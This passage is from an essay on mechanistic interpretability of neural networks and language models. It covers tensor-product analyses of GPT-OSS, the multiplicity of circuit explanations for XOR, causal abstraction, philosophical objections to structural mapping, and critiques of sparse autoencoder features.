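| Both positions | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| No order | present | present | present | present | 1 |

With positions from both the left and the right, all ten copies of the network still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of the lists. They did nearly as well with positions from the right alone, which makes sense because the last letter has to come out first. They did badly with positions from the left alone, although these describe the list just as completely.

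The failures show that the formula can't fit just anything, which makes the success meaningful. For instance, with positions from the left, the formula requires the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, to equal the vector for V M Z. A network's vectors need not satisfy such equations. Having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit either. The neighbour roles, which resemble the units of Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, far outnumber the combined positions but fit worse.

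McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers, on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. Accuracy with the combined positions averaged above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve cases and 97.3 per cent in the other.

They also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Roles without order, which had failed in all the other tasks, worked reasonably well here. The fits were less exact, though, and the best set of roles for the ordinary transformer reached only 87.1 per cent. So these networks mostly develop the structure their task requires, with some traces of order. A set of roles that describes the input correctly may therefore still misdescribe the network.

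### What a full stop contains

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues looked at the vector at the full stop, the first point at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. They tested seven models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

They trained a small transformer to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector alone, to check that the vector contains the sentence. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reconstructed more than 85 per cent of word lists and more than half of more complicated sentences word for word. They then fitted the formula and gave its vectors to the same transformer. With suitable roles, the transformer reconstructed the simple sentences perfectly, and the lists about as well as from the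 real vectors.

The complicated sentences had subordinate clauses, passives and other constructions, so a word's grammatical role no longer followed from its place in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues found that positions in the word order fitted much better than positions in the syntax tree in all seven models. This remained true when they trained the small transformer to write out the sentence's tree instead of its words. Apparently the full stop mainly stores the words in order, and the small transformer does the parsing. A powerful probe can also do this parsing itself.

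The small transformer reconstructed 71 per cent of the complicated sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. Surprisingly, it reconstructed 96 per cent from the formula's imitations of those vectors, even though it was trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the structure in a noisy form, and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, because the small transformer must have learned to rely on this structure. But the formula is also given the correct words and positions directly, rather than from the model, so it can restore information that the full stop's vector has partly lost. A successful substitution therefore doesn't show that the model's own vector contains everything in the formula's version.

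### Four domains in GPT-OSS

The experiment with full stops also can't show whether a language model uses the structure, since a separate transformer produced the output. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, perform six tasks:

| Domain | Task | Example | GPT-OSS's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate the result | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | above 96% |
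| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows | If all gamblers are painters and no polite agents are, no gamblers are polite agents | 76% |
| Code | Predict what a function returns | Putting Q in front of S, M, V gives Q, S, M, V | above 96% |
| Language | Make a sentence passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 94% |
| Language | Change past to present | "helped" becomes "helps" | above 96% |
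| Language | Turn a statement into a question | "The spy would help" becomes "Would the spy help?" | above 96% |

They fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers. Then they replaced the vectors for every part of the input that varied between problems, in all layers at once, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. With the best roles, its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the figures in the table. The largest difference was in arithmetic.

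The roles that did best in all six tasks described positions specific to each task, such as "adjective that modifies the object" or "second letter in the list called y". They were also based on the assumption that each word's vector contains that word and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain "the", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that combines its own position with that of "helped". In the three language tasks, however, roles based on word order did almost as well.

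The formula adds up one contribution for each number in an arithmetic problem, so none of its entries can equal the product of two numbers. The substituted vectors describe the problem, and GPT-OSS apparently still does the multiplication when it writes the answer. This result is compatible with any of the methods of adding described earlier, whether heuristics or a helix. The researchers also wrote the programs that assigned the roles, so the substitution skips the step in which GPT-OSS would have to work out which noun an adjective belongs to.

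### Moving an adjective

If the vectors are sums of parts, it should be possible to replace one part without changing the others. In the letter example, changing CA to CB means subtracting (1, −1) for the old second letter and adding (2, −2) for the new one. This turns (4, 2) into (5, 1), the correct vector for CB, so changing one letter changes both entries.

McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the model's real vectors. Suppose GPT-OSS has read "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". They subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add its vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object. They do this in every layer, for each word whose vector should contain "clever". If the edit works, GPT-OSS behaves as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Here are the success rates for some of the edits, each based on 100 attempts or an average over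 similar edits:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a list | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
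| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent, so some kinds must have done worse than most of these.

Moving "clever" might change only its place in the word order, so McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits like the following:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
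- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both sentences "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but in the first it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order matters, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. For this type of sentence, the matching edits always worked, and edits swapped in from the other sentence never did. The result was less clear for some sentences with relative clauses, where matching edits worked 98 to 100 per cent of the time and swapped ones 39 to 61 per cent. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore contain information about grammatical position that affects its output, though in some constructions this seems to be mixed with information about word order.

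This is more than Ravfogel and colleagues found in BERT, where changing a yes-or-no feature for being inside a relative clause changed the verb. Here an edit can move a particular word to another grammatical position. The information about positions is also spread across the vectors of different words. Editing a word's own vector was nearly enough to replace it, but to move it, the researchers also had to edit the vectors of other words.

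### Pairings that the formula had not seen

None of this shows that the parts are reusable. A network might have one vector for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object". It could add these vectors up, and the researchers could swap them, but no part would stand for "scientist" in both. With enough dimensions, the formula can imitate such a network by learning a separate vector for each pairing.

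McCoy and colleagues therefore left certain pairings out when they fitted the formula. The data used for fitting might include "scientist" in other positions and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. The formula should predict the vector for the missing pairing if the network combines words and roles in a regular way, but it has no basis for this prediction if the pairings are unrelated.

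They checked this reasoning on two networks they built. One represented lists with tensor products, and the other gave every pairing of letter and position its own random vector. Both copied more than 99 per cent of new lists correctly. The formula fitted both networks well when the data used to fit it included every pairing. On pairings missing from that data, it succeeded on the first network but failed completely on the second.

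For comparison, they calculated the best score that guessing could achieve. If the formula knows which words occur in a sentence but can't place two of them, it has a 50 per cent chance of putting them in the right order. With three the chance is about 17 per cent, and with four about 4 per cent. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks trained on letters and for all seven language models, except in some of the models' first layers. In the runs that the researchers used to tune the formula for GPT-OSS, with two unseen pairings in each example, the scores were:

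| Task | Correct with two unseen pairings |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 94% |
| Code | 100% |
| Each of the three language tasks | 100% |

Arithmetic was also the exception in the final tests. GPT-OSS may represent the same number differently in different places, or there may have been too little data to fit the formula, since each place lacked three of the ten digits. Either way, the substitutions and edits in arithmetic don't show that GPT-OSS uses the same part for a number wherever it occurs.

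These scores also depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to encourage the formula to use few dimensions, so that it can't just memorise pairings. In a check on three language models with five unseen pairings, accuracy was 0 without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The networks with known structure suggest that the penalty is a legitimate way to find a regularity, but its effect on accuracy means that a bad score can come from the fitting as well as from the network.

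The pairings were new only to the formula, since GPT-OSS's training data surely included scientists in every grammatical position. The test shows that the network's vectors for familiar combinations follow a regular pattern. It doesn't show that the network could handle a new combination, which networks often can't. In experiments by Kim and Linzen in 2020, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape the vectors into a regular pattern only for combinations that occur in the training data.

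This matters for the original challenge, because people who understand "hedgehog" as a subject also understand it as an object. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported meeting that challenge with a transformer trained on many small invented languages. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others for ways of arranging them. The network sees one colour word only by itself in the examples, then has to use it in a longer phrase.

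*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* tested the same network on new phrases. Suppose "blue" is the word that has appeared only by itself. The network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but was often wrong about "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer to the second is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 46 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent if one also accepts another way of grouping the words. The first phrase is a weak test because its answer is six blue discs, which a network would still get right if it put the parts in the wrong order.

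The network interpreted 51 of 100 random phrases correctly for every assignment of words to colours, and 25 correctly for none. It did worse when the new colour was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one for repeating it once or nine times.

These failures refute the claim about this network. They are weaker evidence about current language models, which are far larger and have seen far more varied text. The paper's deeper objection would apply even to a network that made no errors, because we would still need to explain why its behaviour is systematic. That explanation would have to show what makes the whole set of abilities occur together. The vectors that McCoy and colleagues describe provide part of it, because a network that reuses its parts has these abilities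 for a common reason. But the network's design doesn't guarantee that it will reuse them, so the objection still holds if an explanation has to rule out a mind with only some of the combinations. That requirement may be too strong if the human ability is itself partly learned.

### What the formula leaves open

DISCOVER tests only the roles that researchers think of. It does reject bad choices, and the better roles were not always the more numerous ones. In the syllogisms, 1,772 task-specific roles did better than 1,956 word-order roles. But a richer set of roles can always reproduce a poorer one. If a network stored only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would fit it just as well. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not reduce their formulas to the minimum that would work. They also point out that several rival ways of combining fillers and roles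 are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show that the network uses the original tensor product rather than one of these.

The formula describes states, not the processing that produces them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that GPT-OSS ever computes a tensor product, and they compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They leave to future research how the layers produce these vectors and how later layers use them. A symbolic explanation usually includes rules that act on the symbols, and this one doesn't have them yet.

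The structure is also flatter than a grammar's. In a grammar, phrases can nest inside phrases of the same kind without limit. The roles in these experiments come from a finite list of labels, such as "adjective in the phrase that modifies the subject", and the sentences come from templates with little nesting. Tensor products can in principle represent nested structures, but McCoy and colleagues have not yet looked for them.

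Most of the models tested did contain reusable parts in definite positions, but their output alone could not establish this. The network with a random vector for every pairing copied new arrangements of familiar letters almost perfectly, yet it had no reusable part for any letter. Its output was as systematic as that of the network built with tensor products, but the two differed in whether the formula could predict unseen pairings. That test, along with the successful edits in GPT-OSS, provides evidence about internal structure that output alone does not, though only for particular models and tasks.

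McCoy and colleagues think their results count against the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary. They don't accept the opposite view either, that networks succeed only by implementing a symbol system exactly. They favour what Smolensky called limitivism in 1988, the view that symbol systems are an ideal limit that networks only approximate. They think the edits support this, because a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time, and GPT-OSS did so in about 90 per cent of cases. But some of the failures could equally come from the formula, which only approximates the model's vectors, so the figure doesn't measure how symbolic GPT-OSS is. A better reason not to generalise from these experiments to everything language models do is that a short conventional program could solve all six tasks perfectly. No such program can write ordinary prose, and nobody has yet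 used this method to examine a model while it does that.

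## One network, many explanations

Researchers who find a mechanism inside a network usually test it, but they rarely check how many other mechanisms would pass the same tests. Large models have far too many candidates for anyone to check, although a computer can go through those in a tiny network.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute it. One is to work out OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), then answer 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either is true.

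Interpretability researchers tend to work in one of two directions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that still computes XOR when the rest is removed, and then looked for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. They found all of these in one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

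| What passed the tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuits with a reading, in total | 45,543 |
| Ways to match neurons to the steps of two candidate algorithms | 159 |

An invented network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Its first layer has two neurons, which add up the inputs a and b with different weights:

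| a, b | First neuron (a + 2b) | Second neuron (2a + b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The rest of the network outputs 1 if the total is between 1.5 and 4.5, so it computes XOR correctly. We can read a neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off and counting every value above it as 1. The first neuron computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5, copies b with 1.5, and computes AND with 2.5. The second neuron can compute OR, copy a, or compute AND, depending on the cut-off.

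Three combinations of these readings are consistent with the right answers in all four rows. The first neuron may compute OR and the second AND, the first may compute AND and the second OR, or the first may just copy b and the second a. In the last case, the first layer does not compare the inputs.

Interventions would rule out all three readings. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 but set the second neuron to 3, its value for 1, 1. The total is then 3 and the network outputs 1. If the first neuron computed OR and the second AND, OR would now be 0 and AND would be 1, so the output should be 0. Similar interventions rule out the other two readings. But in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, more than one explanation survived interventions. All 159 matches had passed them, including matches for both algorithms.

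As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. A circuit still computes XOR if we add a neuron that makes no difference, and if one layer only passes a value to the next, the same step can be correctly located in either layer. Méloux and colleagues count such cases as separate explanations. The counts also fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, so some of the variety probably comes from spare capacity. The problem is more serious when two different algorithms fit the same network equally well.

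Large language models might not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues think someone would have to show that. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Any algorithm in any network

The steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate neurons in a trained network, so researchers often apply a map to the activations first, such as a rotation, and then intervene on the new coordinates. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms trained networks run.

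Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. This holds under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, that each layer's activations can lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

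A system with four states shows why. Suppose a device for XOR first goes into state P, Q, R or S, depending on its two inputs, and later answers 1 from Q and R and 0 from P and S. We can label these states in at least two ways:

| State | Inputs | Answer | Labels: first input, second input | Labels: do they differ?, first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Q | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
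| R | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| S | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Under the first set of labels, the device has stored the inputs but not yet compared them, while under the second it has already compared them and only has to read out the result. We can't use interventions to tell which set is right. In state P, changing "do they differ?" from 0 to 1 means moving the device to the state labelled 1, 0, which is Q, and from Q it correctly answers 1. Changing "second input" from 0 to 1 also moves it from P to Q. Every such test succeeds under both sets of labels, because the labels determine which state each intervention leads to.

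A network's activations can be mapped to an algorithm in far more ways than four states can. A powerful enough map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps and choose new activations that lead to the right answer. The map then performs the computation that we attribute to the network, just as a powerful probe can do the parsing itself.

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they can't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues got similar results with them in experiments. They used texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then say that Kristi gave something to someone, stopping after the word "to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner step, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. Before training, a complicated map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language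 models of every size they tried. After training, the match was less accurate for the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

In another experiment, networks had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, these steps were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where in the network each step happens. With a complicated map, the difference between layers disappeared. Even in networks with random weights, the responses to interventions matched the algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time.

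### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Philosophers knew of this problem long before language models existed. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, not what it is made of. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about it. Any seven coins are isomorphic to the days of the week if we may choose which coin counts as earlier than which. So claiming that some relation among the coins has the structure of the week amounts to claiming only that there are seven coins.

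In 1988 Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. He claimed, as Chalmers (1996) puts it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that "every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton". A rock constantly changes in small ways, so it passes through a series of different physical states. If a machine goes through states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, so that the rock goes through the same sequence. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive integers could replace the rock, and that such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

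Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a machine only if the machine's state has parts that correspond to separate parts of the system, and the parts affect each other in the same way in both. The rock's labels cover only the sequence that actually occurred, so they don't specify what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind, because it holds even though the mapping must respect interventions. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that all of them explain what the network does. *Computation in Context* (2024) proposes instead that the claim that a system implements a particular algorithm is no longer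 trivial once the context fixes a specific way of regarding the system as a computer.

The conclusion of the isomorphism fallacy is that the system contains a structure that maps onto the formal description. If any mapping is allowed, this is true of almost any network with the right output, regardless of how the network works. The conclusion is then uninformative rather than false. To make it informative, we have to specify which mappings count.

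### Narrowing the choice

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that a linear map was enough to find the algorithm for comparing pairs in a trained network, although nobody had found its steps in separate groups of neurons. Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training and found that a linear map's success rose roughly in line with the model's ability. A complicated map worked almost perfectly throughout, so its success was not evidence of what the model had learned.

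Using only linear maps requires researchers to assume that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things they would like to find out. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences are a known exception, because they stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model, but researchers who use only linear maps would probably miss one. Some linear maps may also have learned part of the task, because they matched the algorithm more often than the network gave the right answer. The same trade-off led researchers to develop control tasks for probes, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to resolve it.

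Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their networks either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation based on an entirely different algorithm.

The right interventions rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether changing part of a network's activations can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Defenders of the method replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. That is a good reply if the aim is control, but not if we want to know how the network normally gets its answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also account for the parts of the network their explanation leaves out, for instance by showing that those parts have no effect. This would be difficult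 in language models because other components sometimes take over from disabled ones.

The most convincing test is probably prediction on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' complicated map failed on texts with names it had not seen during fitting. McCoy and colleagues relied on the same principle when they left out some pairings of words and roles. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the steps of an algorithm in a language model. They could then predict how well the model would do on variations of the task, such as asking whether a price lies between two amounts in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied the algorithm it already had to the new input.

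To use this test, researchers must decide which new cases matter, and a failure can be hard to interpret. An explanation that fails on unfamiliar names may still be right about familiar ones if the network handles the two differently. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss probes that seem to find a model's representation of truth. Such a probe might instead have found a representation of what experts widely believe, since expert belief and truth agree on most statements. One truth probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study a model's behaviour across many contexts as well as its activations.

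Some explanations may also agree on every possible case. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same motions. Physicists use both, so having two explanations need not be a problem for someone who wants to predict or control a model. But if only one of the explanations includes a tree, someone who wants to know whether the model contains a tree does have a problem.

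### Human output, human mechanism?

A similar fallacy to the isomorphism fallacy concerns human minds instead of grammars. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the "ascription fallacy" in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. It consists of treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation, and then explaining the machine's output with theories of how people produce theirs. Their main example is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many tasks, and its developers present it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

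Da Pelo and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The developers trained Centaur to agree with people's choices, so its agreement is unsurprising. Many mechanisms could produce the same choices. Centaur's activations became more similar to human brain activity during the additional training, but this could be just because the model and the people dealt with the same tasks.

They also compared Centaur with other language models on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. The pattern of choices indicates how far people plan ahead. The other models had no training on the task and received only information about its structure, but they predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training also matched brain activity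 well.

So a model can achieve such a good fit without Centaur's special training. The comparison does not show that Centaur's mechanism is unlike a person's, since the other models might share its mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues go further and say that current AI systems produce human-like output by different mechanisms from people. That may well be true, but it requires evidence about the mechanisms, as does the opposite claim.

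### "Just" predicting the next word

People make the opposite mistake when they deny that a system has some ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A typical example is the claim that a language model can't reason because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". In their view, this claim overlooks later stages of training, which optimise models for things other than predicting text. It also confuses the goal that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

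Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, adds that it is self-defeating to say a model's reasoning isn't real because it is only linear algebra. By the same logic, the linear algebra isn't real either, because it is only logic gates. The same would be true of human reasoning, since one could describe a brain as chemicals sloshing around.

A low-level description can be complete without being the only true one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the view that networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They acknowledge that every network also has a trivial explanation, a record of each calculation it performs on a given input. They observe that this record is a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but usually not a good explanation, because it is neither short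 nor illuminating. Similarly, a record of every voltage in a bracket counter would not include depth, even though the machine keeps track of it.

One can deny that models have a human ability without committing this fallacy. Klein, for example, argues that human language requires formats with more structure than a list, such as trees, and that simple transformers can support lists at best. Klein accepts that transformers represent facts about linguistic structure, and disputes only that they do so in the format people use. The argument may be wrong, and the edits that moved adjectives between grammatical positions in GPT-OSS are a reason to doubt it for newer models. But it is the right kind of argument, because Klein identifies something the ability requires and gives a reason to think the system lacks it.

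### Are the features real?

*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) makes the more sweeping criticism that interpretability researchers mistake statistical patterns for things, which it calls "reification". It is aimed mainly at sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns each of a model's activations into a new list of numbers and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) contrasts this with the classic use of autoencoders, compressing data into a shorter list, much as the older statistical method of principal component analysis does. A sparse autoencoder's list may be longer than the original activation, but nearly all its entries are zero for any given input.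 Researchers then name an entry based on which texts make it active.

Weatherby and colleagues compare this to the history of IQ. Early psychologists noticed that scores on different mental tests were correlated, derived a single factor from the correlations and treated it as a real thing, intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that such a factor can be calculated from any set of variables, and Weatherby and colleagues give the example of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

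Anthropic's best-known feature was active whenever its model Claude processed text or images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held the feature at a fixed value, Claude said it was the bridge. Weatherby and colleagues consider this a cherry-picked example. They point out that language models named the features and that many of the names are poor. In a later experiment by other researchers, "Homer takes us on an epic journey" activated a feature named "numeric values and related words".

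The best reply is that researchers can test claims about a network in ways the psychologists could not. The psychologists had no way to set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value and check whether the person's scores changed as predicted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make such tests part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. A single striking result like the bridge is weak support, but others, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board, are much more systematic.

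This reply defends particular findings, not every named feature. The bridge experiment shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, but the feature could still stand for something broader than its name suggests. The blog post *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. It also reports that different teams who mapped the same model got different results. Some interpretability researchers share these doubts. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of the idea that models work with features are probably true, but the strong versions probably aren't. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* gives the tool the more modest job of suggesting ideas that researchers can then test by other means.

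Weatherby and colleagues also compare interpretability to the experience of Allan Brooks, who came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had invented a new field of mathematics. In both cases, they argue, people follow a chain of associations that feels like discovery, without the tight constraints of normal science. This criticism is fair when a researcher accepts a feature's name because it sounds right, but much less fair to experiments that can fail, such as the attempt by McCoy and colleagues to describe a list-reversing network with positions counted only from the left. Interpretability researchers also test their own methods this way. Sutter and colleagues tried a standard method on networks that had learned nothing and discovered how little a successful intervention can mean.
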